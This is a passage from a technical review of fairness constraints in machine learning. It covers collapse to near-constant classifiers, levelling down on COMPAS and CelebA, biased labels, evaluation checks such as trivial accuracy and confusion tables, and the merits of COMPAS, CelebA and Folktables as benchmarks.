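They conclude that fairness penalties can make a network less fair on new patients than no penalty at all. The test column supports this for two of the three penalties, but the test set has only 234 images. On the validation set, which has about 45,000, every gap is tiny and the penalties make little difference. The safer conclusion is that the penalties didn't help much. The penalty on unequal losses shrank the test gap, but it increased the disparity between age groups.

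In their CelebA experiment, a face recognition network identified women less accurately than men. A penalty on unequal losses made the network fairer on the training photographs but much less accurate on them. On photographs of new people, the accuracy gap between men and women barely changed. A larger penalty reduced accuracy further and still didn't close the gap. A large drop in training accuracy therefore doesn't show that a penalty has made a network fairer on new data.

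### Constraints on census data

The most systematic recent comparison of constrained training methods uses US census records from Oklahoma rather than COMPAS or CelebA. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. In the training data, 31% of white people and 21% of everyone else earned more than that. The researchers ran four constrained algorithms ten times each, alongside ordinary training and a tuned fairness penalty.

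| | Test error | Gap in positive rates, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.9% | 19.6 |
| Fairness penalty | 21.1% | 18.2 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 20.6 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 22.3% | 16.6 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 17.2 |
| Plain augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 11.6 |

If white people are a majority of the sample, predicting "no" for everyone is wrong for 26% to 31% of people. Every algorithm did better than that on average. The algorithm that reduced the gap the most also came closest to the constant answer, but more than half of the gap remained.

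The constraint in this benchmark limits the difference between the groups' average *losses*, which makes a flat model a worse solution. Suppose a network gives everyone a score of 0.28, roughly the overall base rate. Its average log loss is about 0.1 higher for white people, because more of them are high earners and a low score is a worse guess for a high earner. A flat score meets the constraint exactly only at 0.5, where high and low earners incur the same loss. The absence of collapse here is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with a limit on positive rates.

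In a second task, with five groups defined by marital status, the penalty and the constrained methods performed about equally well once Kliachkin and colleagues had tuned them, though the penalty was more sensitive to its weight. They note that no existing algorithm has a guarantee for this kind of problem, where neither the loss nor the constraints are smooth or convex.

### Which conditions go with collapse?

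Strong penalties have the most support. On COMPAS, Zhong and Tandon lost over half of the advantage at their largest weight, and Lei and colleagues' CelebA network gave nearly everyone in the minority group the same label once they added a penalty. But weights are hard to compare across studies. On the same CelebA task, one team searched weights up to 10 and another up to 500. The same weight can also have different effects within one study. When Zhong and Tandon swapped one standard component of the small network that estimates the f-divergence and kept the weight at 9, accuracy on COMPAS rose from 60.6% to 66.7%, and the gap rose from 0.018 to 0.108.

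A **large original gap** also seems to matter, at least for accuracy. With the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, accuracy fell by one to three points on COMPAS, where the original gaps were 13 and 17 points, and by about 13 points on CelebA, where they were 42 and 52. The datasets and networks differ, so the comparison is suggestive at best, and a model can lose accuracy without collapsing.

The case for **weak features** as a cause of collapse is mostly theoretical. A model with few useful features has few ways to close a gap except by flattening its scores, and accuracy did fall more in the study with 10 COMPAS features than in the one with 405 columns. However, the two studies differed in several other ways, and neither varied the features while holding everything else fixed. COMPAS also has much weaker features than CelebA, yet the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty preserved more of the advantage on COMPAS.

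Models can collapse even when the label isn't rare. The population search found its constant classifiers on "Attractive", which splits CelebA almost in half. A rare label doesn't always cause collapse either, since MinDiff left the blond-hair networks well above trivial accuracy. A constant classifier sacrifices less accuracy when the label is rare, because trivial accuracy is higher, but none of these experiments varied how common a label was.

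The evidence on small groups comes mainly from Lei and colleagues' CelebA experiment, where the majority's extreme base rate explains most of the collapse. Group size alone may have a much smaller effect.

Researchers directly varied only one condition, model size, and larger networks didn't collapse. Instead, they fit the training data closely enough that the penalty vanished. This result applies to equal-opportunity penalties with weights up to 1.5. A demographic-parity penalty doesn't vanish when a network fits its training data, so large networks could still collapse under it, as the constant classifiers in the population search suggest.

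## Does closing the gap help the worse-off group?

A model can shrink a fairness gap by lowering the higher rate without changing the lower one, which philosophers call *levelling down*. In experiments on CelebA, fairness training often went further and made predictions less accurate for both men and women. The main defence of such training is that recorded labels can be unfair, so a loss of measured accuracy may be a real improvement.

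### What levelling down looks like

The apprenticeship firm accepts 80% of the future finishers in group A and 60% of those in group B. It could satisfy equal opportunity in several ways:

| | Finishers accepted in A (of 300) | Finishers accepted in B (of 100) | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current decisions | 240 | 60 | 0.20 |
| Raise B's rate | 240 | 80 | 0 |
| Meet in the middle | 210 | 70 | 0 |
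| Lower A's rate | 180 | 60 | 0 |
| Reject everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is the same in the last four rows. Lowering A's rate denies 60 people a place and helps nobody in B. Rejecting everyone is the extreme case, and it leaves every finisher in both groups without a place.

It matters whether places are scarce. If the firm has only 390 places, extra places for B have to come from A, which isn't levelling down because B gains. A cancer test is different because missing one patient's tumour doesn't help find another's.

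If being flagged as a likely reoffender is the harm, the COMPAS experiment by Lei and colleagues comes close to pure levelling down. Parity training doubled the share of white defendants flagged but barely changed the share of non-white defendants flagged. Their reweighted version helped non-white defendants by flagging fewer of them. Reporting only the fairness gaps would make the two outcomes look much alike.

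### Accuracy for men and women on CelebA

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues tested whether fairness methods help the group on which an ordinary network performs worse. They trained networks to predict 13 CelebA attributes, including blond hair, smiling and eyeglasses, with "Male" as the sensitive attribute. The table gives averages over the 13 attributes before and after applying each of seven existing methods. The baselines differ because the methods come from different codebases.

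| | Accuracy, worse group | Accuracy, better group | Lower true positive rate | Equal opportunity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 89.5%, 89.1% | 93.7%, 93.4% | 57.1%, 59.7% | 15.2, 7.7 |
| Domain-discriminative training | 89.5%, 89.4% | 93.7%, 93.7% | 57.1%, 55.1% | 15.2, 15.1 |
| Domain-independent training | 89.5%, 88.9% | 93.7%, 93.0% | 57.1%, 66.1% | 15.2, 9.6 |
| Adversarial training | 89.5%, 88.1% | 93.7%, 93.2% | 57.1%, 40.7% | 15.2, 18.9 |
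| Adding synthetic images | 90.1%, 89.9% | 94.5%, 94.0% | 61.3%, 61.3% | 12.5, 9.1 |
| Fairness penalty | 90.1%, 87.9% | 94.5%, 94.4% | 61.3%, 52.3% | 12.5, 3.8 |
| FairMixup | 91.4%, 86.4% | 93.9%, 90.4% | 72.9%, 44.3% | 8.0, 3.6 |

Accuracy in the worse-off group fell under all seven methods. In the better-off group, it fell under six and stayed the same under the seventh. Zietlow and colleagues call such results *Pareto inefficient*, meaning that a change could benefit someone without harming anyone. Here, that change would be going back to the ordinary network.

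The results for true positive rates are more mixed. Domain-independent training, which gives men and women separate outputs in one network, raised the rate for both but lowered accuracy by about half a point. Someone who mainly worries about missed positives might prefer it. The fairness penalty closed most of the gap by lowering both rates, the higher from 74% to 56% and the lower from 61% to 52%. It also reduced accuracy by 2.3 points for the group with lower accuracy and by almost nothing for the other, so the accuracy gap grew. A partial collapse toward predicting "no" would lower true positive rates in this way, but the paper doesn't report how the scores were spread.

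To explain the results, Zietlow and colleagues split each group's error into label noise, *bias* (systematic mistakes that remain whatever the training sample) and *variance* (mistakes that depend on which examples happened to be in the sample). A large network can fit all its training data, so they treat bias as close to zero. They also set label noise to zero because each photograph has only one label, which is generous given CelebA's contradictory labels. That leaves

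gap on new photographs ≈ |variance in group A − variance in group B|

A penalty computed on the training data can't measure this difference. Training can still shrink the gap by making the network worse, for example by adding noise to the gradients. This argument, like the similar one by Veldanda and colleagues, doesn't apply to demographic parity.

The g-SMOTE method aims to help the worse-off group by giving it more varied training data. It uses an image generator to blend a photograph with similar ones that have the same label. An adaptive version measures each group's performance on held-out photographs during training and adds blended images from the group doing worst. This version raised the worse group's accuracy from 90.1% to 90.4%, but the lower of the two groups' true positive rates fell from 61.3% to 59.8%, and the equal opportunity gap grew by almost two points.

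Much simpler changes to the images helped more. In a separate comparison, RandAugment, a standard set of random distortions, raised the worse group's accuracy from 89.2% to 90.2%, and adding g-SMOTE raised it by less than 0.2 points more. Adaptive g-SMOTE was more useful when the groups combined gender with the label, as in worst-group training. In that setting, it raised the lowest group accuracy by about six points but lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points.

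Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) found similar results in a larger comparison, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They tuned each method separately on seven image datasets, and ordinary training just as carefully. A penalty on the gap between groups made results worse for both groups on five datasets and helped one group at the other's expense on the other two. RandAugment improved results for both groups on all seven, even though the performance gap between them widened slightly on five. That widening conflicts with Tan and colleagues' claim that RandAugment also consistently improves parity.

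### Networks that separate men from women

The alternative to flattening scores is to shift each group's scores separately, which requires information about each person's group. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* that parity-trained networks extract this information from the photographs.

Researchers used each of nine CelebA attributes as the prediction target, with each of the other eight as the sensitive attribute, for a total of 72 pairs. For each pair, they trained networks with 12 penalty weights, then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to recover the sensitive attribute from its last layer. A larger penalty went with more accurate recovery in 71 of the 72 pairs, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. When the target was "Attractive", the linear classifier's accuracy at recovering gender rose by more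 than eight percentage points, to 98%.

These results cover only the networks that avoided collapse. Large penalty weights can produce a "trivial near-constant classifier", so Lohaus and colleagues discarded every network that kept less than a quarter of the ordinary network's advantage over a classifier that always gives the same answer.

They also built a network that treats the groups differently by design. It has one output f for the target and another output g for gender, and combines them:

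F(x) = f(x) + a₁ × g(x) + a₂

Because g is close to 0 for one gender and 1 for the other, the middle term effectively sets different thresholds for men and women. With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, the formula matched a parity-trained network's "Attractive" labels about as closely as retraining the network from a new random start did.

This let Lohaus and colleagues test what would happen if the network mistook someone for the other gender. They replaced each person's g with the other gender's median. For the fairest networks, about 30% of people got a different "Attractive" label, compared with about 7% after only retraining a network. For "Smiling", where the penalty had reduced the gap only from 15 points to 10, few labels changed and the test was inconclusive. The evidence is indirect because the swap changes the reconstruction, not the parity-trained network itself.

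The finding matters because US law separates *disparate impact*, where a seemingly neutral practice burdens one group, from *disparate treatment*, where people are treated differently because of their group. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, prohibits different cutoff scores on employment tests by race or sex, even as affirmative action. Lohaus and colleagues argue that inferring someone's gender can count as using it. They also argue that their two-output network plainly applies different cutoffs, and that a parity-trained network that behaves the same way should get the same legal verdict. An employer who trained a hiring model for parity to avoid disparate impact could then be liable for disparate treatment, even if the model never received anyone's gender.

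No court has settled this question for neural networks in the way they propose, and they claim only that some methods have the problem on some datasets. They add that EU law allows more latitude, and they call for legal reform in the US. Still, under their argument, designers may have to choose between letting a network infer gender and accepting flattening.

### Levelling down by default

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down follows from how researchers set the problem. An equality requirement fixes the gap between groups but not the level, which is then chosen to maximize accuracy. Changing the labels of borderline cases loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some. Raising B's rate by 20 points would use up B's borderline cases and then require changes to clearer ones. Raising B by 10 points and lowering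 A by 10 can be done with borderline cases alone, which loses less accuracy. The separate thresholds that Zeng and colleagues derived for demographic parity follow this pattern, with one rising as the other falls.

In this kind of solution the worse-off group does gain, and the objection is to the harm to the better-off group. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a cancer-screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Developers first relabel borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. When further false alarms become unacceptable, a gap remains, and the developers can close it only by relabelling some white patients as low risk. Cancers in those white patients then go undetected, and no Black patient benefits.

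The proposed alternative is a *minimum rate constraint*, which requires some rate to be at least m in every group. Lowering the better-off group's rate does not help satisfy it. On the census dataset Adult, Mittelstadt and colleagues raised the minimum positive rate step by step. Women's rate rose until it matched men's, and then both rose together. For the same gap between the groups, this reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did. They also raised women's rate only as far as parity training would have, without changing men's, and this was more accurate than parity training.

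A minimum rate doesn't rule out every constant classifier, since accepting everyone satisfies any minimum positive rate or true positive rate. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) raises the same problem for cancer screening, where sending everyone for follow-up tests would be the obvious answer if missed cancers were the only harm. Scarce resources can rule out accepting everyone. So can requiring a minimum true negative rate as well as a minimum true positive rate. These two rates add up to 1 for a constant answer or coin toss, so neither can meet two minimums that add up to more than 1.

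*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provides software that enforces such minimums by choosing a threshold for each group on held-out data. Averaged over 26 CelebA attributes, requiring a true positive rate of at least 75% in each group gave 87.3% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary network with one adjusted threshold. With a minimum of 90%, the accuracies were 81.8% and 77.6%. Delaney and colleagues call their method a form of positive discrimination and warn that it may be inappropriate in many settings for legal or ethical reasons. Minimum rates therefore avoid levelling down but do not solve the disparate-treatment problem.

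### Can equality justify the loss?

Strict egalitarians think that equality is good in itself, so a world in which everyone is equally badly off is better in at least one respect than an unequal one. The usual reply, the levelling-down objection, is that an outcome can't be better if it is better for nobody. Most egalitarians are pluralists who also value welfare, so they can grant that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect and still reject it when the losses are large, as they would be if a cancer-screening classifier gave every patient the same answer.

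Equality that makes some people worse off can also be justified by its consequences. In Benton County, Oregon, officials stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite this as levelling down that worked in favour of the excluded group, because it was temporary and pressured the state. They contrast it with Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. A developer could copy the Oregon tactic by making a model worse for a company's most valuable customers until the company fixed it for everyone else.

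Another possible reason to make the better-off group worse off is to reduce entrenched advantages. Colleges that have overfunded men's sports may be unable to give women's teams the same amount, so they have to cut the men's budget. But that again involves a scarce resource. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that such reasons rarely apply to current machine learning practice, because few researchers say what a loss to the better-off group is supposed to achieve.

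*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, which would make levelling down impossible. But if the worse-off group can't reach the other group's level, there may be no classifier that meets both requirements.

### When the labels are biased

So far, accuracy has meant agreement with recorded labels. If those labels understate one group's true positives, a fairness constraint can improve the model.

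Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 500 of them qualified. Qualified people succeed 90% of the time and others 10% of the time. The records are correct for group A but miss a random 60% of the successes in group B. A qualified person in B then has only a 36% chance of a positive record, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way accepts nobody from B.

| | Accuracy on recorded labels | True accuracy |
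|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85% | 70% |
| Most accurate classifier under equal opportunity | 78% | 90% |

The constrained classifier accepts the qualified people in both groups. It looks seven points worse than an ordinarily trained one but is actually 20 points better. Equal opportunity works here because the missing successes are a random sample of all successes, so the true positive rate measured on the remaining ones is still right.

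Blum and Stangl proved a result of this kind, and Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, strengthened it. The theorem assumes that the groups have equal true base rates and that the best classifier accepts the same share of each. Bias affects only one group, which makes up a share r of the population. A fraction βₚ of its positives and βₙ of its negatives get into the dataset, and a fraction ν of those positives are wrongly recorded as negative. Let δ be the largest chance that anyone's true label differs from the best prediction. Equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if both of these hold:

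(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r × [(1 − δ)(1 − 2ν)βₚ − δβₙ] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r × [(1 − δ)βₙ − δ(1 − 2ν)βₚ] > 0

In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.26 and 0.86. Sharma and Deshpande show that the conditions are also necessary if δ is the same for everyone. They derive separate conditions for demographic parity.

COMPAS may not meet the first condition for this guarantee. Its positive label is rearrest, and heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods would leave more white reoffenders unrecorded, so white defendants would be the mislabelled group. Suppose that 51% of both groups really reoffend and that police catch every Black reoffender. The recorded white rate of 39% would then mean that the records miss about 24% of white reoffenders. With white defendants making up 40% of the two groups, and no other gaps in the data, the condition requires δ to be below about 0.45, which means that everyone's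 outcome must be at least 55% predictable. Outcomes for many defendants with middling scores are probably less predictable than that. Because δ varies between defendants, recovery may still be possible when the condition fails, but it is no longer guaranteed.

The other assumptions are harder to defend. Nobody can check from the Broward file whether true reoffending rates are equal. Police miss offenders of both races, and their chance of catching someone probably depends on neighbourhood and criminal record, so the errors aren't random. COMPAS therefore probably doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, though label bias may still explain part of the gap. In the result from Lei and colleagues, flagging twice as many white defendants is levelling down if the records are right, but at least partly a correction if they miss many white reoffenders.

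### Leaving no group worse off

Some recent work makes avoiding levelling down part of the goal. Under *fairness without harm*, each group's average loss must be no higher than it would be with ordinary training. This excludes any constant classifier that does worse than the ordinary model in at least one group. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) proposes a method for this in which a shared network extracts features from each case and a separate classifier for each group makes the predictions.

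Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, use a related two-part definition. *Rationality* means that each group does at least as well with its own classifier as with one trained on everybody, and *envy-freeness* means that no group would do better with another group's classifier. Their method learns how to divide people into groups while it trains the classifiers, without using race or gender.

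On ProPublica's COMPAS file, the method was 65.7% accurate with two learned groups, compared with 63.8% for a single model. In another comparison on the same data, separate models for each race were 62.0% accurate, compared with 64.7% for the learned groups. The separate models may have done badly because splitting a small dataset by race left less data for each one. But the method protects the groups it finds, so these results don't show whether both Black and white defendants were at least as well off as before.

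A no-harm rule also depends on the labels used to measure harm. In the biased-records example, the equal opportunity classifier lowers group B's recorded accuracy from 80% to 66%. The rule would therefore reject the classifier, even though it raises B's true accuracy from 50% to 90%.

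## How should fairness methods be tested, and should COMPAS and CelebA still be used?

When a results table reports only accuracy and a fairness gap, a nearly constant classifier can look successful. Six further checks expose different kinds of collapse, and most of them need only the predictions and labels that researchers already have. These checks are still needed with a better dataset, because a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction has no fairness gap on any data.

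### Six checks on one results table

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which of 1,000 patients will return within a month, so that it can offer them extra care at home. Group A has 600 patients, of whom 120 return, and group B has 400, of whom 40 return. A paper compares ordinary training with four fairness methods and reports these invented results:

| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
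| Ordinary training | 91.6% | 0.100 |
| Method P | 84.6% | 0.010 |
| Method Q | 84.0% | 0.005 |
| Method R | 86.2% | 0.000 |
| Method S | 90.2% | 0.030 |

Every method removes at least 70% of the gap, and none loses more than eight points of accuracy. Someone who cares most about parity would pick R. But only S is a usable fair classifier, as the figures that the paper left out make clear (each cell gives A, then B, where there are two numbers):

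| | Positive rate | Balanced accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Middle 90% of scores | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18%, 8% | 82% | 70%, 60% | 5%, 2% | 0.01 to 0.85 | 0.93, 0.92 |
| P | 2%, 1% | 53% | 7%, 8% | 1%, 0% | 0.05 to 0.42 | 0.91, 0.90 |
| Q | 1%, 0.5% | 51% | 3%, 3% | 1%, 0% | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.54, 0.53 |
| R | 12%, 12% | 69% | 55%, 13% | 1%, 12% | 0.01 to 0.80 | 0.93, 0.50 |
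| S | 15%, 12% | 79% | 60%, 70% | 4%, 6% | 0.01 to 0.82 | 0.92, 0.91 |

P and Q do poorly when compared with trivial accuracy, the accuracy of giving every patient the same prediction. Predicting that nobody returns is right for 84% of patients. P beats that by 0.6 points, and Q doesn't beat it at all. The accuracy floor that Dushatskiy and colleagues tried in their CelebA search applies the same check automatically. R passes the check overall but fails it in group B, where R is right for 80.5% of patients and a constant prediction would be right for 90%.

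Positive rates by group show which constant prediction a model is close to. P selects only 2% of A and 1% of B for extra care, although 20% and 10% return, so it is close to rejecting everyone. Checking these rates also reveals when a model rejects everyone in just one group. It doesn't reveal random selection, so R's rate of 12% in each group looks normal even though R selects people at random.

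Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. A constant answer or a coin toss gets 50% whatever the base rate, so readers can tell whether a model beats chance without knowing how common the label is. Simson and colleagues used it to compare fairness methods on 44 datasets, where it ranged from about 20% to 100%. Overall balanced accuracy can still make a model look better than it is when base rates differ between groups. Choosing everyone in A and nobody in B gives 59% here, even though it uses only the patient's group.

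The full confusion table for each group (the counts of true and false positives and negatives) shows that R chooses at random in group B. R selects 55% of the patients who return and 1% of the others in A, but about 12% of both in B. If a paper has room for one addition, it should be this table, because readers can calculate trivial accuracy, positive rates and balanced accuracy from it.

P's scores still rank patients well, so a lower threshold would restore useful predictions, though it would probably also bring back some of the gap. Q's scores hardly rank patients, so no threshold will help. A paper should therefore report the AUC along with the spread.

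The last check is to plot accuracy against the gap across the full range of penalty weights. The curve shows whether a model becomes fairer gradually or jumps to giving every patient the same answer. It needs a baseline, such as a mixture that uses the ordinary model for a random share w of the hospital's patients and predicts "no" for the rest. The mixture's accuracy is 84 + 7.6w percent and its gap is 0.1w. At P's gap, it is 84.8% accurate, slightly better than P. At S's gap, it is 86.3% accurate, well below S. R also beats the mixture, so the curve can't replace the confusion table.

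A tougher baseline is an ordinary model with a separate threshold for each group. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, conjecture that no method beats this baseline on their census datasets, because a well-tuned ordinary model is already close to the best possible there. A method that can't beat separate thresholds needs some other advantage, such as not using group membership when it makes decisions.

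### Equal averages, different distributions

The fairness gap itself can mislead. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two groups. In the first group of five people, four score 0.4 and one scores 0.9. In the second, all six people score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so the gap in average scores is zero. But if a "yes" requires a score of at least 0.5, 20% of the first group get a "yes", compared with everyone in the second.

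They propose two measures that compare whole distributions. Let f(x) be the density of a group's scores at x, and F(x) the share of the group that scores x or less. The *area between probability density curves* (ABPC) and the *area between cumulative density curves* (ABCC) are

ABPC = ∫ |f_A(x) − f_B(x)| dx, which lies between 0 and 2

ABCC = ∫ |F_A(x) − F_B(x)| dx, which lies between 0 and 1

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. ABCC has a simple interpretation, because |F_A(x) − F_B(x)| is the gap in positive rates at threshold x. ABCC is therefore the average gap over all possible thresholds. In the example it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16. ABCC is never smaller than the gap in average scores. Either measure is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution, and then the positive rates match at every threshold.

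Han and colleagues tested existing methods on predicting whether someone has a job from census records, with gender as the sensitive attribute. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict a person's group from the classifier's output, and the classifier learns to prevent this.

| | Ordinary training | Penalty on average scores | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 81.6% | 77.7% |
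| Gap in average scores | 0.067 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Gap in positive rates | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| ABPC | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| ABCC | 0.071 | 0.033 | 0.010 |

The penalty removed 94% of the gap in average scores but only about half of the difference between the distributions. Adversarial training removed most of both but lowered accuracy by four points. The penalty is good enough for someone who always uses a threshold of one half. But a college that admits a different number of students each year has to move its threshold, and the gap may then return.

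A completely flat classifier passes both tests, since both groups then have the same single score. The tests differ for nearly flat classifiers. If training shrinks every score toward the mean by a factor k, ABCC shrinks by the same factor, as does the gap in average scores, so flattening the scores is enough to improve ABCC. In theory, stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change ABPC unless they become exactly equal. In practice, researchers have to estimate the densities by smoothing, and too much smoothing would hide the difference between two narrow distributions.

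One of Han and colleagues' own results may be an example of this. On Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute, adversarial training gave 76.3% accuracy, about one percentage point better than predicting a low income for everyone. The gap in positive rates between men and women was only 0.003. ABPC averaged 0.88, close to the ordinary network's 0.99, and varied widely between runs. This pattern would appear if everyone received almost the same score but men's and women's scores still differed slightly, though the paper doesn't report how spread out the scores were. Neither the gap in positive rates nor ABPC uses the true labels, so neither measures how well a classifier predicts.

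### How much do retrained models disagree?

All of these checks describe a single trained model. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, asked how much predictions change when researchers train the model again on a slightly different sample. They typically drew 101 random samples from the same training data, trained a model on each, and compared the predictions for every person in the test set. *Self-consistency* is the chance that two of these models agree about a person:

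self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1))

where B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers that predict "no" and "yes". It is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With 101 models, a value below 0.7 means that at least 19 disagree with the majority.

For random forests (collections of decision trees) on COMPAS, about half of the defendants had scores below 0.7. Nearly a quarter had scores close to 0.5, meaning their predictions depended almost entirely on which training sample happened to be drawn. This instability was about the same across racial groups. On Adult, it was worse for men than for women.

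Cooper and colleagues then had the models vote and withheld a prediction whenever self-consistency was below 0.75. On Adult, this reduced the error rate from 17% to 8% among the people who got a prediction. Among those who didn't, the error rate would have been close to 40%. But on COMPAS, almost half of the defendants would get no prediction from voting random forests. A variant that combines models before the vote abstains less often but makes more errors.

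Most surprisingly, they found that most fairness benchmarks look close to fair once unstable predictions are accounted for, even without a fairness method. On COMPAS, logistic regressions had an average false positive rate of 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants. With voting, the gap was two to three percentage points. Error rates by group varied widely between individual models, so a study that trains only a handful may report a large gap, or a large improvement, by chance.

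The finding about unstable predictions is convincing, but the near-fairness may depend partly on how the rates were calculated. The reported false negative rates for Adult, 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, are implausibly low as shares of high earners. Ding and colleagues' model missed 42% of white high earners and 53% of Black high earners on almost the same data. If 5.3% is instead a share of all women, it implies a normal miss rate of about one half, because about 11% of women in 1994 earned enough to count as high earners. If the COMPAS figures are also shares of everyone in the group, dividing them by the share not rearrested gives false positive rates of about 28% and 21%. That gap of seven or eight points is smaller than the 21 points ProPublica found for the COMPAS tool itself, but it isn't negligible.

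The finding also concerns error rates, so averaging over models can't be expected to remove a demographic parity gap that comes from different base rates. High self-consistency doesn't rule out a collapse to near-uniform predictions either, since models that always predict "no" agree perfectly.

### The case against COMPAS

Fabris and colleagues selected the 558 articles in their survey by searching titles from seven major conferences and related workshops for words such as "fair", "bias" and "parity". They described all 226 datasets they found and got feedback from 79 dataset creators and other experts. They concluded that none of the three most popular datasets is a good general-purpose benchmark. Adult's prediction task is artificial. German Credit dates from the 1970s, and applicants' sex can't be determined from the column many researchers use for it. COMPAS is more recent and its task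 is realistic, but it has the errors and biased labels described earlier. It also includes obvious identifiers alongside criminal histories, so anyone can work out who the defendants are.

Bao and colleagues argue that pretrial risk data is a poor basis for claims about real-world outcomes, and they question whether any criminal justice benchmark can be beneficial. Removing the 998 wrongly included people wouldn't answer that objection. They suggest using well-designed simulations instead, in which the researcher knows the true labels and can check whether a fairness method recovers them. But a researcher can design a simulation, even unintentionally, to suit a favourite method. Fabris and colleagues point out that an old public dataset at least wasn't created to fit the algorithm.

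Critics worry most that benchmark results will influence policy. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law paper, uses COMPAS as a case study and concludes that fairness constraints don't reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. It treats the data as evidence about a real tool, which is closer to ProPublica's original purpose than most machine learning papers are. But one county's rearrest records are weak evidence for a general claim about how fairness constraints affect accuracy in criminal justice.

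The usual argument for keeping COMPAS, that researchers need it to compare new methods with old ones, is weak because earlier papers didn't all use the same data. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* examined 69 publications that used COMPAS. Ten didn't explain how they had handled race, and the other 59 handled it in eight different ways. Of these 59, 38 discarded some groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept the data as it was. To compare a new method with an old one, a researcher has to rerun the old method on identically prepared data, and could also run both methods on a better dataset.

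On the usual version of COMPAS, ordinary models are about 12 percentage points more accurate than a classifier that always gives the same answer. COMPAS can therefore still show whether a method collapses to near-uniform predictions, as long as the paper reports the accuracy of that constant classifier. It is a bad dataset for ranking methods that differ by a point or two.

### CelebA is harder to replace

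One objection to CelebA is that many of its labels are inconsistent or matters of opinion. Experiments with new methods can easily inherit this problem. In one experiment, *FairSplit* (2026) learns a fair representation of CelebA photographs by predicting high cheekbones, an attribute on which Wu and colleagues' annotators could not agree. Another objection is that equal treatment on these tasks has no clear connection to anyone's welfare. Fabris and colleagues raise this objection to face datasets in general, where fairness usually means similar performance across groups "without much regard for downstream benefits or harms".

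CelebA is still useful because it has enough photographs to train a deep network from scratch, and its 40 attributes have very different base rates, so researchers can vary how rare a label is without changing the images. Dropping the "Attractive" label would be a better first step than dropping the dataset. Annotators almost always agree about eyeglasses, for example, so if a method collapses on that label, annotator disagreement can't explain the collapse.

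### Census tasks and larger collections

Ding and colleagues wanted to replace the Adult dataset, and their work is also the most developed alternative to COMPAS for tests on tabular data. They first showed how much results on Adult depend on its income cutoff of $50,000. A logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. Always predicting an income below the cutoff would be nearly as accurate for these two groups, because 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less than that, so their higher accuracy is little evidence of an advantage. With a cutoff near $25,000, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more than it did at $50,000.

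Their replacement, a software package called Folktables, builds prediction tasks from a large annual census survey. It covers five years, all 50 states and Puerto Rico. Unusually, the paper gives trivial accuracy beside every model:

| Task | People | Constant answer | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
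| Same address as a year ago | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| Employed | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

These datasets are large enough that random variation in test results is tiny, which solves one of COMPAS's problems. Because they cover separate states, they can also show how results vary by place, which data from a single county can't. Giving each group its own threshold to achieve parity lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others, and a model that met parity in one state often failed to meet it in another.

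The census tasks also have faults. They cover only the United States, and predicting a person's commute doesn't match any real decision about that person. On the address task, logistic regression is only 0.1 points more accurate than a constant prediction, a smaller margin than on COMPAS, so a collapse to constant predictions would barely change the accuracy.

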